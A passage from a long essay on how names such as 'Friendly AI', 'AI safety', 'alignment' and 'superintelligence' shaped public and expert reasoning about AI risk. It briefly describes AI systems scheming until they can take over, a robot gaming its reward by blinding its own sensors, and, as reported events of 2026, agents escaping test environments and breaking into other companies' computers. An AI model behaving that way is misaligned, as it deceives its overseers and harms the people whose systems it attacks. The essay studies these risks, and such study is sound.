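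Hanson answered that the bias continues after the first step, because people keep adding compatible features to a scenario no matter how many it already has. He conceded that the review mentioned no data directly testing this. If he is right, people should lower their confidence in each feature separately, but doing so still leads to a mixture more often than to his peaceful crowd.

*Our Thinking*, an online collection of Hanson's posts, includes two later ones that extend the argument. In 2012 he called futurism probably the most far-mode subject. He guessed that the futurists who get the most attention repeat one clear idea, while the most accurate ones use hundreds of clues, many of them weak. In 2022 he suggested that people who think abstractly may reduce a question with many parameters to "a simple binary split". He was explaining why people treat things such as love and medicine as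 sacred, but the remark might also explain why people so readily divide superintelligences into Friendly and unfriendly ones. However, Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile supports the division for a reason unrelated to distance.

### Predictions for the two statements of the problem

Someone who says that humanity must avoid an unfriendly AI asks listeners to imagine a machine that lies in the future, may never exist and has little in common with them. The machine is distant in three of the four ways, so the theory predicts that listeners will think about it abstractly, asking why it would be dangerous, relying on their general beliefs about technology and paying little attention to how anyone would build or stop it. Someone who says that a team must work out how to keep an AI's goals stable describes work that people like the listener could start this month. The theory predicts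 that listeners will then think about who would do the work, what it would cost and what to try first.

Either phrase can make AI seem remote or close, depending on the example. Friendly AI can sound remote when people describe it as the machine that will end involuntary death, and unfriendly AI sounds close when it is a traffic controller that runs over pedestrians. Adding a date might also affect how close the AI seems more than changing the adjective does. An unfriendly AI that a company may build by 2030 seems closer than a Friendly one that our descendants may build.

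People might still act even if the danger seems far away. If Liberman and Trope are right, people who judge a distant plan care more about whether they would like the result and less about whether the plan will work. An ambitious project to build a Friendly superintelligence could therefore be more attractive while it seems far off than when work on it is about to start.

### From general arguments to a particular test

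In *Near-mode thinking on AI* (2024), AI safety researcher Olli Järviniemi describes moving from rehearsing the standard arguments, such as the one about instrumental convergence, to thinking in concrete detail. The example is designing the exact tests that developers should run on GPT-5, then OpenAI's next major model. The tests would have to show whether the model was capable enough for people to worry about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training and testing only until it can take over.

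A year earlier he had been confident that scheming was basically the default outcome and the main source of existential risk from AI. He now thought he had been overconfident, because he had not worked through the skills a model would need to scheme. A superintelligence would have all of them, but knowing this did not help him design a test for GPT-5, and it made him less able to judge whether scheming would become a problem before or after AI acquired other abilities.

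In another case, concrete thinking would have made Järviniemi expect more from AI. The probability on a prediction market that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had long been about 25 per cent, which he considered too high. In 2024, a Google DeepMind system came within one point of gold, and the probability jumped to 70 per cent. Järviniemi decided that he had been wrong to assume that the task required "Real Intelligence", by which he meant a stronger general model than any that existed. He should have asked which methods DeepMind would try and how well they would work.

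Järviniemi also began to take automating alignment research seriously once he had sketched how somebody might do it. A model would read good papers, propose a hundred follow-up ideas and develop experiments, and copies of the model would write the code and run them. He expected this simple version to fail for dozens of reasons. One commenter pointed out that the same process would speed up AI research in general, so it would be neutral for safety at best. Another replied "Too near!", arguing that the much larger risks would come from systems that understood their own situation, and that these systems would arrive soon after the models Järviniemi had in mind. Someone who concentrates on testing the next model may be unprepared for a danger that first appears in the one after it.

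Järviniemi's account fits the theory, but it is also what one would expect if he had simply learned more, since designing a test requires finding out things that a general argument leaves out. His work, information and way of thinking all changed together, so we can't tell from his experience which of them changed his opinions.

### The largest test of the theory

Calderon and colleagues tested the theory's first step, that distance leads to abstraction. They collected data from 11,775 participants, with a median age of 20, at 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions. Participants chose between two descriptions of each of several everyday actions. For locking a door, they could choose "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". Each person's score was the number of abstract descriptions they chose.

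The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one kind of distance and then to a close or distant version of it. For time and space, they repeated influential experiments from 1998 and 2006, which had only 32 and 68 participants. They found no suitable original experiments on social distance or likelihood, so they adapted these designs for both.

They report the results as d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary from person to person. In the experiment on time, people who imagined doing the actions tomorrow chose an average of 9.09 abstract descriptions out of 19, and people who imagined doing them next year chose 9.41. The standard deviation was about 4, so d is 0.32 ÷ 4, or 0.08. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the "next year" group would outscore a random person from the "tomorrow"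 group about 52 per cent of the time. With the original experiment's d of 0.92, it would be 74 per cent.

| Kind of distance | Close and distant versions | Effect on felt distance (d) | Effect on abstraction (d) | Original effect on abstraction (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow; next year | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Space | A flat near the participant's city; one near a distant city | 1.22 | 0.04 | 0.55 |
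| Likelihood | A 95 per cent chance that a friend will move house; a 5 per cent chance | 1.98 | 0.03 | – |
| Social | A similar person; a dissimilar person | 1.58 | −0.27 | – |

Participants clearly felt that the distant versions were more distant, but the abstraction of their descriptions hardly changed. To test social distance, the experiment might have asked a British woman of 24 to imagine the actions of Hannah, who was 26 and had similar interests, or of Paul, who was 44 and had little in common with her. Participants chose more abstract descriptions for people like themselves, the opposite of the predicted effect. Before the experiments began, a reviewer had noticed a possible cause, that the abstract descriptions tended to sound more positive. Participants seem to have been flattering people who resembled them. When Calderon and colleagues allowed for how positive the descriptions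 were, the social effect shrank to 0.006.

The same adjustment raised the effect of time to 0.12, so time may well make a very small difference. A researcher would need about 4,900 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.08, but the median experiment on this question had 70. If journals publish mainly the small experiments that happen to find an effect, the published effects will be too large. A 2015 meta-analysis of earlier experiments found a medium-sized effect, but a 2024 reanalysis that corrected for this kind of bias put the direct effect of distance on abstraction near zero.

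The study tested abstraction, not the judgements or behaviour that might follow from it. Its questionnaire measures whether people think about why or how someone does something, but not other sides of abstraction, such as sorting things into broader categories. A subject stranger or more frightening than painting a room next year, such as human extinction, might also produce a larger effect. However, the effects were no larger in laboratories where participants felt a greater difference in distance, which gives little reason to expect that more distance would increase them.

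These results weaken Hanson's argument and the predictions about Friendly and unfriendly AI, because both assume that distance makes people think abstractly. His warnings about forecasts could still be right for simpler reasons. People who predict events fifty years ahead wait a long time to learn whether they were wrong, and they leave out details because nobody knows them.

### Fear and scepticism about climate change

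Many people also see climate change as something that will happen later and to strangers. Campaigners have often recommended "proximising" it, or emphasising effects close to home. *“Proximising” climate change reconsidered* (Brügger, Morton and Dessai, 2016) identifies four earlier studies of whether this makes people more willing to act, none of which clearly showed that it does. In one, British participants received information about flooding either in the UK, with photographs of recognisable places, or in continental Europe. The two groups' attitudes towards limiting climate change did not differ.

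Brügger and colleagues thought construal level theory could explain this. They expected distance to change what people base their decisions on rather than how willing they are to act. Fear is an immediate reaction, so they expected it to matter more when the danger seemed close. Scepticism is a set of general beliefs about whether humans are changing the climate, so they expected it to matter more when the danger seemed distant. In their first experiment, 80 psychology students in the UK read a text about climate change that referred three times either to the UK or to the whole world. Across this experiment and a second one, participants with the closer perspective relied more on fear when judging the risks and deciding what to support, and those with the distant perspective relied more on scepticism.

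If Brügger and colleagues are right, local examples of climate change should be more persuasive than global ones to people who are frightened of it but doubt the science, while global examples should be more persuasive to people who accept the science but aren't frightened. These effects might cancel out in an average over both groups, which could be why the earlier studies found so little.

The evidence for this explanation is thin, though. In the second experiment, the researchers tried to vary how frightened participants were, but this did not produce the predicted pattern. The pattern appeared only when they used the fear that participants reported, so it might come from something else that frightened people have in common. They also asked the students in the first experiment to sort 30 effects of climate change into groups, expecting those who read the global text to think more abstractly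 and use fewer, broader groups. The number of groups did not differ significantly. Reading about the UK may have changed what the students relied on, but apparently not by making them think more concretely.

A similar result for AI would mean that people rely more on fear when they hear of an imminent danger, and more on their general beliefs about technology when they hear of a distant one. Campaigners then could not assume that presenting the danger as closer would increase overall support.

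### Near-term and long-term concerns

By the mid-2010s, AI researchers were arguing about near and distant risks. Some worked on problems such as privacy, biased algorithms and accidents with self-driving cars, while others worried about superintelligence. Baum (2016) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that many people in AI disliked the attention superintelligence was getting. Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, called it "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today".

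This complaint does not depend on construal level theory, because officials have limited time and money, and work on one problem can leave less for another. People who feared superintelligence could reply that work on a problem that may take decades to solve should start early. Researchers later tested in an experiment whether warnings about extinction draw the public's concern away from present harms.

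Several scholars thought it was unhelpful to divide near-term from long-term concerns about AI. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, calls the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and proposes that they reconcile through their shared interest in AI. He considers it more useful to distinguish people who develop AI for intellectual reasons from people who develop it to benefit society. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, call the perceived divide a mistake, because the two sets of issues have many connections and researchers who focus on one have good reasons to take the other seriously. Ó hÉigeartaigh was executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he was not dismissing the larger dangers. A method for finding out why a program refused somebody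 a loan might later help researchers work out what goals a far more capable system is pursuing.

Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone objected in 2020 that "near-term" and "long-term" combine several different disagreements. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of their paper lists timescale, the capabilities of AI, and deeper disagreements about values and facts. People usually call issues near-term if they are fairly well understood, have concrete examples and come from recent progress in machine learning, and long-term if they might arise far in the future from much more advanced systems. But an issue can have some of these features without the others. A government could use today's surveillance technology to keep itself in power for generations, and an advanced AI could arrive soon, while people still understood it poorly.

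According to construal level theory, people associate the different kinds of distance with one another. Researchers in this dispute had also used the same words for more than one kind. A listener who hears that a risk is "long-term" cannot tell whether the speaker thinks it is many years away, unlikely or merely hard to picture, and may assume all three. The listener can make this mistake whether or not distance makes people think abstractly, and the speaker can prevent it by giving a date and a probability.

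*Bridging the gap*, a paper on AI policy, borrows the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure without agreeing on the reasons for it. Someone who fears discrimination and someone who fears an AI takeover could both want outside experts to examine AI systems before companies release them. They would probably disagree about what the experts should look for and which examinations to pay for first, so their agreement might break down when a budget has to be set.

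### Shorter timelines and the incidents of 2026

Calling the danger from superintelligence "long-term" makes sense only if superintelligence is a long way off. By 2026 some of the people building AI no longer thought it was, and Amodei was warning of a possible takeover of the internet within a year. Experts' forecasts still differed widely and depended partly on how surveys worded the question.

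A shorter timeline can change people's priorities without changing how abstractly they think. If someone discounts future harm by 3 per cent a year, a harm 30 years away counts for 41 per cent as much as the same harm today, while one 3 years away counts for 92 per cent. With 30 years left, people can also reasonably hope that others will have better tools for the problem. With 3 years left, researchers have to choose projects that will produce results in time. If people became more worried as timelines shortened, they may have been responding sensibly to the new dates, so their reaction would not show that the old vocabulary had made the danger seem remote.

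During 2026, AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into the computers of other companies. People could discuss these incidents without imagining a distant future or an unlikely event, and the victims were ordinary companies. The incidents were also hard to sort into near-term and long-term concerns, because a break-in is an immediate, familiar security problem but also evidence about whether developers could keep a more capable system under control.

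People who took AI risk more seriously after these incidents had received new information as well as a closer example. The new information gave them reason to raise their estimates even if distance has no effect on thinking, so their change of mind is weak evidence for construal level theory. Others may not have connected the incidents with superintelligence. An engineer could read about the attacks, improve the company's network security, and still regard an AI takeover as a problem for the next century.

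## How the public names for the danger changed after 2012

While researchers were replacing "Friendly AI" with "alignment", people who wanted to reach a wider audience tried other names for the danger. Most of the new names appeared after something else had changed, such as the audience, the evidence or the government in power, so it is hard to tell whether any of the names altered people's reasoning.

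### "AI risk"

In April 2012 Wei Dai asked why the Singularity Institute and LessWrong discussed a sudden AI disaster so much more than other ways to lose the future. His post, *against "AI risk"*, lists a biological or nanotechnological disaster, a very destructive war, and harmful ideas that spread until they override people's values. It also lists two dangers from uploads, which are human minds running on computers. Uploads might copy themselves until they had barely enough resources to survive, or a single upload might take control and settle for a much poorer future than the universe could support. The institute's director was writing a series called "AI Risk and Opportunity", and Dai objected that the title assumed a conclusion before the analysis had begun. He also thought dwelling on one scenario sometimes made the group look like a doomsday cult.

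Carl Shulman, who had researched several of these dangers, replied that most of them were AI risks. An upload is an artificial intelligence by the standard definitions, and he thought changes in the values of humanity's successors could reasonably count too. He considered the other dangers smaller or less neglected. Governments and Bill Gates already paid attention to biological threats, for example, and experts on nuclear winter had told Shulman a nuclear war was very unlikely to kill everyone.

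Dai answered that "AI risk" brought a much narrower set of dangers to mind. Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the only one about AI, mentioned none of the three dangers on Dai's list that Shulman counted as AI risks. Dai asked whether many people understood the phrase more narrowly than Shulman did, and whether a newcomer would conclude that the group cared only about a few scenarios. Shulman replied "Yes." His definition was reasonable, but someone who pictures a machine suddenly destroying civilisation won't think of impoverished uploads on hearing "AI risk", even if the speaker means to include them.

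Finding a better phrase was harder. Dai proposed "Singularity-related risks and opportunities", but Shulman thought that "Singularity" suggested a sudden intelligence explosion even more strongly than "AI" did. Someone else offered "Threats and Opportunities Associated With Profound Sociotechnological Change", which covers everything on Dai's list but is probably too general to bring any of it to mind.

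The phrase "AI risk" had come to suggest a sudden explosion because people at the institute had been writing about explosions for years, though neither word means that. In this case, their reasoning gave the name its meaning. The phrase could still have misled a newcomer who learned it before the reasoning.

### The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI

The institute had a similar problem with its own name. By September 2012 it had asked LessWrong readers for alternatives in *Suggest alternate names for the “Singularity Institute”*. The post describes a potential supporter who sent a summary of the institute's mission to an AI researcher. The researcher saw the word "Singularity" and, apparently without reading further, sent back a critique of Ray Kurzweil's graphs of accelerating technological change, a topic the summary had not mentioned. Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* had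 given the word a meaning that the institute did not intend.

The suggestions included the Center for AI Safety and A.I. Impacts Research. Eleven years after *Creating Friendly AI*, some people close to the institute no longer wanted to use its main term in public. One participant strongly objected to putting "Friendly" in the name because it was a technical term that people were very likely to misunderstand. Another thought that a layman who took the word literally would have a roughly correct idea of the work. Someone replied that the layman might imagine androids designed to be friends with people, or some kind of therapy. One person feared that "Safety" might sound as unsophisticated as "Friendly", and another preferred "Safe AI" because "AI Safety" could suggest a group that lobbies for workplace regulations.

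The institute changed its name in January 2013, mainly because Singularity University had bought the Singularity Summit the month before and the institute had agreed to end the confusion between the two organisations. In its announcement, MIRI (2013) explained that researchers had said during its market research that they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and had warned that an organisation's activities can change. MIRI therefore chose a name that gave almost no indication of its purpose, as university departments often do.

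The institute's mission remained the same, but it now needed to persuade mathematicians and computer scientists to work with it, and a dull name suited that audience. It had passed its rationality training to another organisation, and MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) describes a shift from "movement-building" to technical research. The institute decided to concentrate on research before it changed its name, but the new name may then have made that research easier to pursue.

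Later in 2013, one of MIRI's leaders commented under Dai's *Reframing the Problem of AI Progress* that finding a "new framing for AI risk talk" had been on their to-do list for months. The leader was repeatedly giving a talk called "Effective Altruism and the End of the World", revising it after each presentation to keep the explanations that got the best response. Christiano was also testing framings, mostly on exceptionally able people. These tests could show which version an audience liked, but not what caused the difference, because both the talk and the audience changed each time. The explanation people liked also may not have been the one they understood best.

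### "Robust and beneficial"

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, released the open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* on 11 January 2015. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reports over 70 initial signatories, and more than 11,000 people eventually signed. The institute's letter does not contain the words "risk", "superintelligence" or "extinction". Its signatories asked for research on how to gain the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls", and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

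Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Soares and Christiano signed the letter, as did Yann LeCun and Oren Etzioni, who both argued publicly against fears of superintelligence. A letter about Friendly and unfriendly AI would probably not have attracted all of them. The wording let people who disagreed about the danger ask for the same research, although there is no sign that it changed any of their beliefs.

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, an accompanying article by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), shows how much the phrase could cover. It begins with unemployment, the legal liability of self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. It doesn't discuss machines that surpass people at most cognitive tasks until the second half, where it argues that a modest amount of research is justified even if such machines are unlikely, just as home insurance is justified even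 if a fire is unlikely.

Their section on robustness restates part of the old problem in the language of software engineering. Verification concerns the question "Did I build the system right?", while validity concerns "Did I build the right system?" For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible could empty its container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt again. An engineer might prove that the robot meets its specification, but the specification should have described a clean floor. An AI that covers the Solar System with smiley faces has the same fault, but a reader could take the vacuum cleaner example seriously without believing in an intelligence explosion.

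Others described the mildly worded letter in more alarming terms. Two days after its release, the encyclopaedia publisher World Book covered it under the headline *Scientists and Tech Leaders Warn of Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2015). World Book reported that the signatories wanted society to control AI's potential risks, then turned to the threat, familiar from science fiction, of AI conquering and oppressing humanity.

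### "Accidents"

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote for people who worked on machine learning. They define an accident as harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that results from a badly designed system. Their examples involve an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- It knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- It disables its own vision so that it will not find any mess, having been rewarded for seeing none.
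- It throws away somebody's phone, because its designers cannot check every decision about what counts as rubbish.
- It experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- It moves from an office to a factory and uses methods that are dangerous there.

Amodei and colleagues thought these problems were ready for experiments. They noted that public discussion had focused on "extreme scenarios" involving superintelligence, and argued that this could lead to needless, imprecise speculation. They expected the same basic problems to become more important as AI advanced.

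"Accident" conveys indifference better than "unfriendly" because people don't expect an accident to involve malice. The robot breaks the vase because its goal does not mention vases, much as Yudkowsky's traffic controller ran over pedestrians. The word also covers harms ranging from a broken vase to a paperclip maximiser, so people who doubt that the maximiser will ever exist can still work on preventing smaller accidents.

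*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) focuses on accidents, which leaves out people who use AI to do harm. It also sets aside privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, although Amodei and colleagues supported work on all of them. The paper sorts accidents by where the design process went wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of these categories with real cases to find what the technical scheme misses. For example, such a scheme has no obvious place for a manager who ignores a warning or a customer who uses a system in a situation it was not designed for.

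"Accidental" can also suggest that something has broken, but a paperclip maximiser would work exactly as built. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) still uses the word for unintended harm, but explains that it does not mean that the harm is random or that every part has malfunctioned. A system can do its assigned task well and still cause what its designers were trying to avoid. Yudkowsky had to give similar warnings about "unfriendly".

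Amodei's later career is a small test of whether the word confined people's thinking. In 2016 he preferred to discuss accidents without invoking superintelligence, but ten years later, when he thought the evidence had changed, he warned of an AI takeover of the internet.

### Krueger's history of "AI safety"

David Krueger, an AI researcher who was a founding research director at the UK government's AI institute, gives a participant's history in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* (2026). He writes that people adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 to make concern about extinction more respectable by grouping it with problems such as self-driving car crashes. He thinks this partly succeeded but also made the term less useful for discussing extinction. Yarin Gal, the institute's other research director, used the label for himself but left out the word "existential".

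The phrase is older than Krueger suggests. In April 2012, the introduction to the *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* described the Singularity Institute as studying "AGI safety", and the institute considered calling itself the Center for AI Safety that year. In January 2015, CSER called Yudkowsky and Bostrom "AI safety researchers". That June, Soares, MIRI's new director, described its subject as "long-term AI safety". All of these uses refer to people who worried about very advanced AI, and come from those people or their allies.

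Krueger's claim that the meaning of "AI safety" broadened is better supported. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues wrote that public discussions often used the term to mean reducing the risk of accidents, which could be of any size. Krueger's explanation of their motive is harder to check. They said they wanted precision and the chance to run experiments. They may also have wanted respectability, but Krueger cites only their paper, which doesn't mention it.

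Krueger says that others popularised the term "existential safety" to resist this dilution, though he helped popularise it too. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. They thought one cause was that most relevant work also applied to smaller problems, so researchers used those problems as examples when explaining it. This fits Krueger's later account, although in 2020 he and Critch welcomed the overlap because it could lead to useful collaborations.

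In their abstract, Critch and Krueger describe their subject both positively and negatively, as people had done with Friendly AI. "Framed in positive terms", it is how to steer research towards humanity's long-term survival, and "in negative terms", it is which existential risks AI might create. But they think AI could cause extinction without becoming superintelligent or even matching humans in general intelligence. They also consider dangers that no single machine's goals would explain, such as unsafe races between developers and people becoming too dependent on AI. They concentrate on extinction rather than catastrophes in general because it is relatively concrete and almost everyone agrees it would be bad. That choice leaves out a future in which people survive but lose most of what they care about.

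*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the subject, applies the newer name "AI existential safety" to a period that includes Yudkowsky's writing in the 2000s, when he called his subject Friendly AI.

Krueger also recalls that "alignment" once sounded more closely tied to extinction than "safety" did, as he wrote in his doctoral thesis in 2021. Five years later, a researcher told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". One conversation is weak evidence, but it suggests that a word's associations depend on who has been using it lately. A contributor to *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone* blames a community that was bad at defining its words and slipped "complicated empirical claims" into its definitions, and rejects the idea that outsiders corrupted a clear term. The dispute between Christiano and Dai over what alignment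 includes supports that criticism.

### "Notkilleveryoneism" and "extinction"

Yudkowsky and others then promoted the name "AI notkilleveryoneism", which was meant to be impossible to broaden. It began partly as a joke, and its ugliness helped because companies were unlikely to use it for work such as keeping a chatbot from swearing. The same contributor sympathized with the joke and proposed three levels. "AI safety" would cover all negative effects of AI, "AI existential safety" only existential catastrophes, and "notkilleveryoneism" only the risk that an AI deliberately kills everyone.

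The term describes only something to prevent. It leaves out both the good future that the builders of Friendly AI hoped for and Dai's slow decline into a mediocre future. *AI Notkilleveryoneism*, a short blog post of 10 May 2023, welcomes the fact that people could suddenly talk about the danger of AI killing everyone, but says it still felt weird to discuss stakes "higher than merely killing all humans". The post links the change to an open letter that spring calling for a pause in AI development, and to Yudkowsky's response that a pause was not enough.

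On 30 May, twenty days after that post, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement. This non-profit is separate from the Singularity Institute, which had considered the same name. The signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind. LeCun, who had signed the 2015 letter, did not sign.

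The sentence states the worst outcome but not how it would happen or what anyone should do. Someone who expected a superintelligence to take over could sign it, and so could someone who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus. Its comparisons may lead readers towards particular remedies, since governments respond to pandemics and nuclear weapons with public agencies and treaties. But people who already wanted treaties might have chosen those comparisons for that reason.

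The order of events suggests that the statement followed a change in opinion. ChatGPT had been public for six months and GPT-4 for two and a half, and the blogger had noticed earlier in May that talk of extinction was becoming acceptable. The statement made such talk more acceptable still. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* included in its background reading a *New York Times* headline about the "Risk of Extinction" and a *Financial Times* article about "god-like AI". MIRI, which in 2013 had chosen a name that would not embarrass researchers, was by then addressing governments and the public, and could refer them to newspapers that used stronger language than its name.

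### From safety to security

Governments took up the word "safety" in 2023, when the UK held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The word was missing from the titles of the next three meetings, which were the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. "Action" and "impact" can also cover investment, public services and jobs, which matter more than extinction to many of the countries that attended, and they don't indicate whether AI is dangerous.

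In Paris the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, told the audience that he had not come to talk about AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago", but about AI opportunity. The Trump administration had taken office three weeks before, but the French organisers were already using "Action" in the title before the American election, so the administration did not cause the change. A host that wanted to attract investment had its own reasons to avoid a title that suggested danger.

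Days after the Paris summit, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

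According to Krueger, the Trump administration and people with interests in technology had confused "AI safety" with "wokeness", and used the confusion to dismiss worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. He thinks early work on racial and gender bias in language models made this easier, and that the attack led to some rebranding as "AI security". He is not sure how successful the attack was. The British promise that the institute would avoid the subjects of bias and free speech fits his account well, since ministers were distancing it from topics its American critics disliked.

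The name may affect the work's reputation more than the work itself. The British institute changed its name for political reasons, but much of its research continued. Before the change, it was already testing whether models could help with cyber-attacks and dangerous weapons. In July 2025, five months after it put "security" in its name, it announced funding for alignment research, which concerns the goals of AI systems.

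"Security" brings back one of the problems with "unfriendly", because it usually implies an enemy, such as somebody who wants to steal a weapon or break into a network. An AI that breaks into a company's computers to finish a task may have no wish to harm the company. The company still needs to keep it out, and "security" is a useful word for that work, but it is less useful for finding out why the AI tried to get in.

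### "Superintelligence" enters politics

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that people could develop it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported doing so. More than 134,000 people have signed, about twelve times as many as signed the institute's 2015 letter. In ten years the institute had gone from asking researchers to study how to make AI beneficial to asking everyone to support a ban.

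The number of signatures doesn't show that the stronger wording was more persuasive. The 2015 letter appeared years before most people had used a chatbot, and few of the public would want to sign a letter asking for a research programme. The statement shows that campaigners could now use "superintelligence" when addressing the public. The word also lets supporters oppose one kind of AI without opposing medical software or translation, although they then have to say where superintelligence begins.

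In March 2026 the same institute's website added the Pro-Human AI Declaration, whose summary says that "humanity faces a fork". On one path, companies replace people in more and more roles and power concentrates in unaccountable institutions. On the other, trustworthy AI adds to what people can do and protects their dignity and liberty. This again divides the future into good and bad, but the outcome depends more on what companies and institutions do with AI than on the goals of a single machine. The framing draws in workers and voters who may never have worried about extinction, but it is less useful to someone who thinks that even a machine built with the best intentions might kill everyone.

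President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The voluntary accord deals with the companies' internal controls and outside auditors. The signatories of the 2025 statement had used "superintelligence" for something that nobody should build yet, but the accord left the companies free to keep building it. Trump adopted the word after a summer in which AI agents had attacked other companies' computers and the industry's leaders had asked for a slower pace, but he did not adopt Yudkowsky's conclusion about superintelligence.

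## How wording changes experts' answers

In 2011, when people around the Singularity Institute still spoke of Friendly AI, LessWrong member Alexander Kruel began emailing AI researchers to ask how dangerous they thought AI was. *Interview series on risks from AI* includes his email, which describes an informal interview for a community blog. The replies probably come closest to showing how researchers outside the institute's circle reacted to the word "friendly". But Kruel changed his questions along the way and did not randomly assign the versions, so the replies aren't an experiment. Later surveys randomised some of their wording, but not the use of "friendly".

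### "Provably friendly"

Kruel asked whether it was important "to figure out how to make AI provably friendly to us and our values" before anyone tried to build artificial general intelligence. He explained this in brackets as "non-dangerous".

The answers ranged from "No" to Richard Loosemore's "Absolutely essential". Loosemore also thought the task easy, and blamed the Singularity Institute for relying on techniques that made it impossible. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, wanted to spend slightly more on the problem immediately and vastly more as general AI came closer. William Uther thought it worthwhile for a few researchers. Donald Loveland considered it important to try, but did not believe anyone would succeed.

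Many of the objections were to the word "provably". Stan Franklin replied that proofs occur only in mathematics. Leo Pape said that air travel would be much safer if people could prove how even simple machines behave. In *QA with experts on risks from AI 3*, Pei Wang asked what would have happened if the Wright brothers had needed to prove an aeroplane safe before building one. J. Storrs Hall compared the demand to forbidding births until somebody can prove from a baby's DNA that it will never sin. Laurent Orseau suggested "provably epsilon-friendly", meaning that the chance of failure is known to be tiny, but he was unsure whether even this was possible.

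These researchers may still have been worried about AI. Orseau thought the problem quite important, and Wang accepted that AI could lead to human extinction, as he thought physics, chemistry and biology could. Kruel had combined two questions, whether the danger deserves attention and whether a proof is possible, so counting the negative answers would underestimate the concern. Respondents also had to guess what the proof was supposed to establish. One LessWrong commenter understood it to show only that an AI kept its original goal while improving itself, which is a much weaker claim than that the AI will treat people well.

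Fewer people objected to "friendly", but their answers fit the worry that the word makes people think of emotions. Pat Hayes saw no reason for a machine to have any emotional stance towards people, "friendly or unfriendly". He imagined a superintelligent machine as a harmless, unworldly boffin who wants only to be left alone to think. This doesn't address the paperclip argument, since a machine that wants only to think could still take other people's resources to do it. In *QA with experts on risks from AI 2*, Peter Bentley predicted that intelligent computers will be "very friendly", because humans are such effective killers that it would be stupid to get in their way. Eray Ozkural remarked that one person's friend is another's enemy. Later writers had much the same difficulty with "aligned".

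Uther's answer suggests that vocabulary was only part of the problem. He expected AI to resemble the sorcerer's apprentice more than the Terminator, so he had indifference in mind rather than malice. But he found accidents caused by indifference less worrying because the AI would not be trying to hurt anyone. Changing his mind would have required an argument about how much harm an indifferent machine could do.

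### Kruel rewrites his questions

A commenter complained that researchers would not know what "provably friendly" meant. Kruel then asked how important it was to research the risks of an AI capable of radical self-modification before attempting to build one. The commenter thought this question was much less "mind-killing".

In one batch of ten interviews, four people answered the new version of the question and six answered the old one. Of the four, Kevin Korb called the matter the key issue in the ethics of AI and said that research might need to stop if nobody could make a good case for continuing. John Tromp thought its importance would grow as people gave computers more control over industry and medicine. Michael Dyer worried mainly about robots that could build their own factories, and Monica Anderson said the matter was not very important. These four disagreed about the risk's importance,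 but they all discussed the risk, while three of the six who answered the old version questioned the idea of friendliness or proof.

With so few people, this difference could easily be due to who got which question. Kruel had also changed the question's substance, not just its wording, since researching a risk is a much weaker requirement than proving its absence. He kept "provably" in his question about extinction, and Korb objected that little is provable outside mathematics.

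A commenter also suggested asking researchers to suppose that a self-improving AI would become possible in 100 years, and then asking how important it would be to know by then how to make it friendly. Kruel refused because he thought this wording would lead people to the desired answer, and he imagined an expert replying, "How important is your life to you?" He thought the dispute was about whether the hypothesis was true, not what would follow if it were. The commenter replied that he should ask about the likelihood of such an AI separately. This seems right, because an expert who answers "not important" to a combined question may mean that the machine is impossible, that it is harmless, or that nothing can be done about it.

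The phrase "human-level" caused similar trouble. Several researchers replied that intelligence has no single scale, and that computers already surpass people at some things and fall far short at others. Kruel eventually asked about AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Nilsson had already substituted his own question, which was when AI could do around 80 per cent of human jobs at least as well as people. He gave a 10 per cent chance by 2030, 50 per cent by 2050 and 90 per cent by 2100.

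### What the numbers meant

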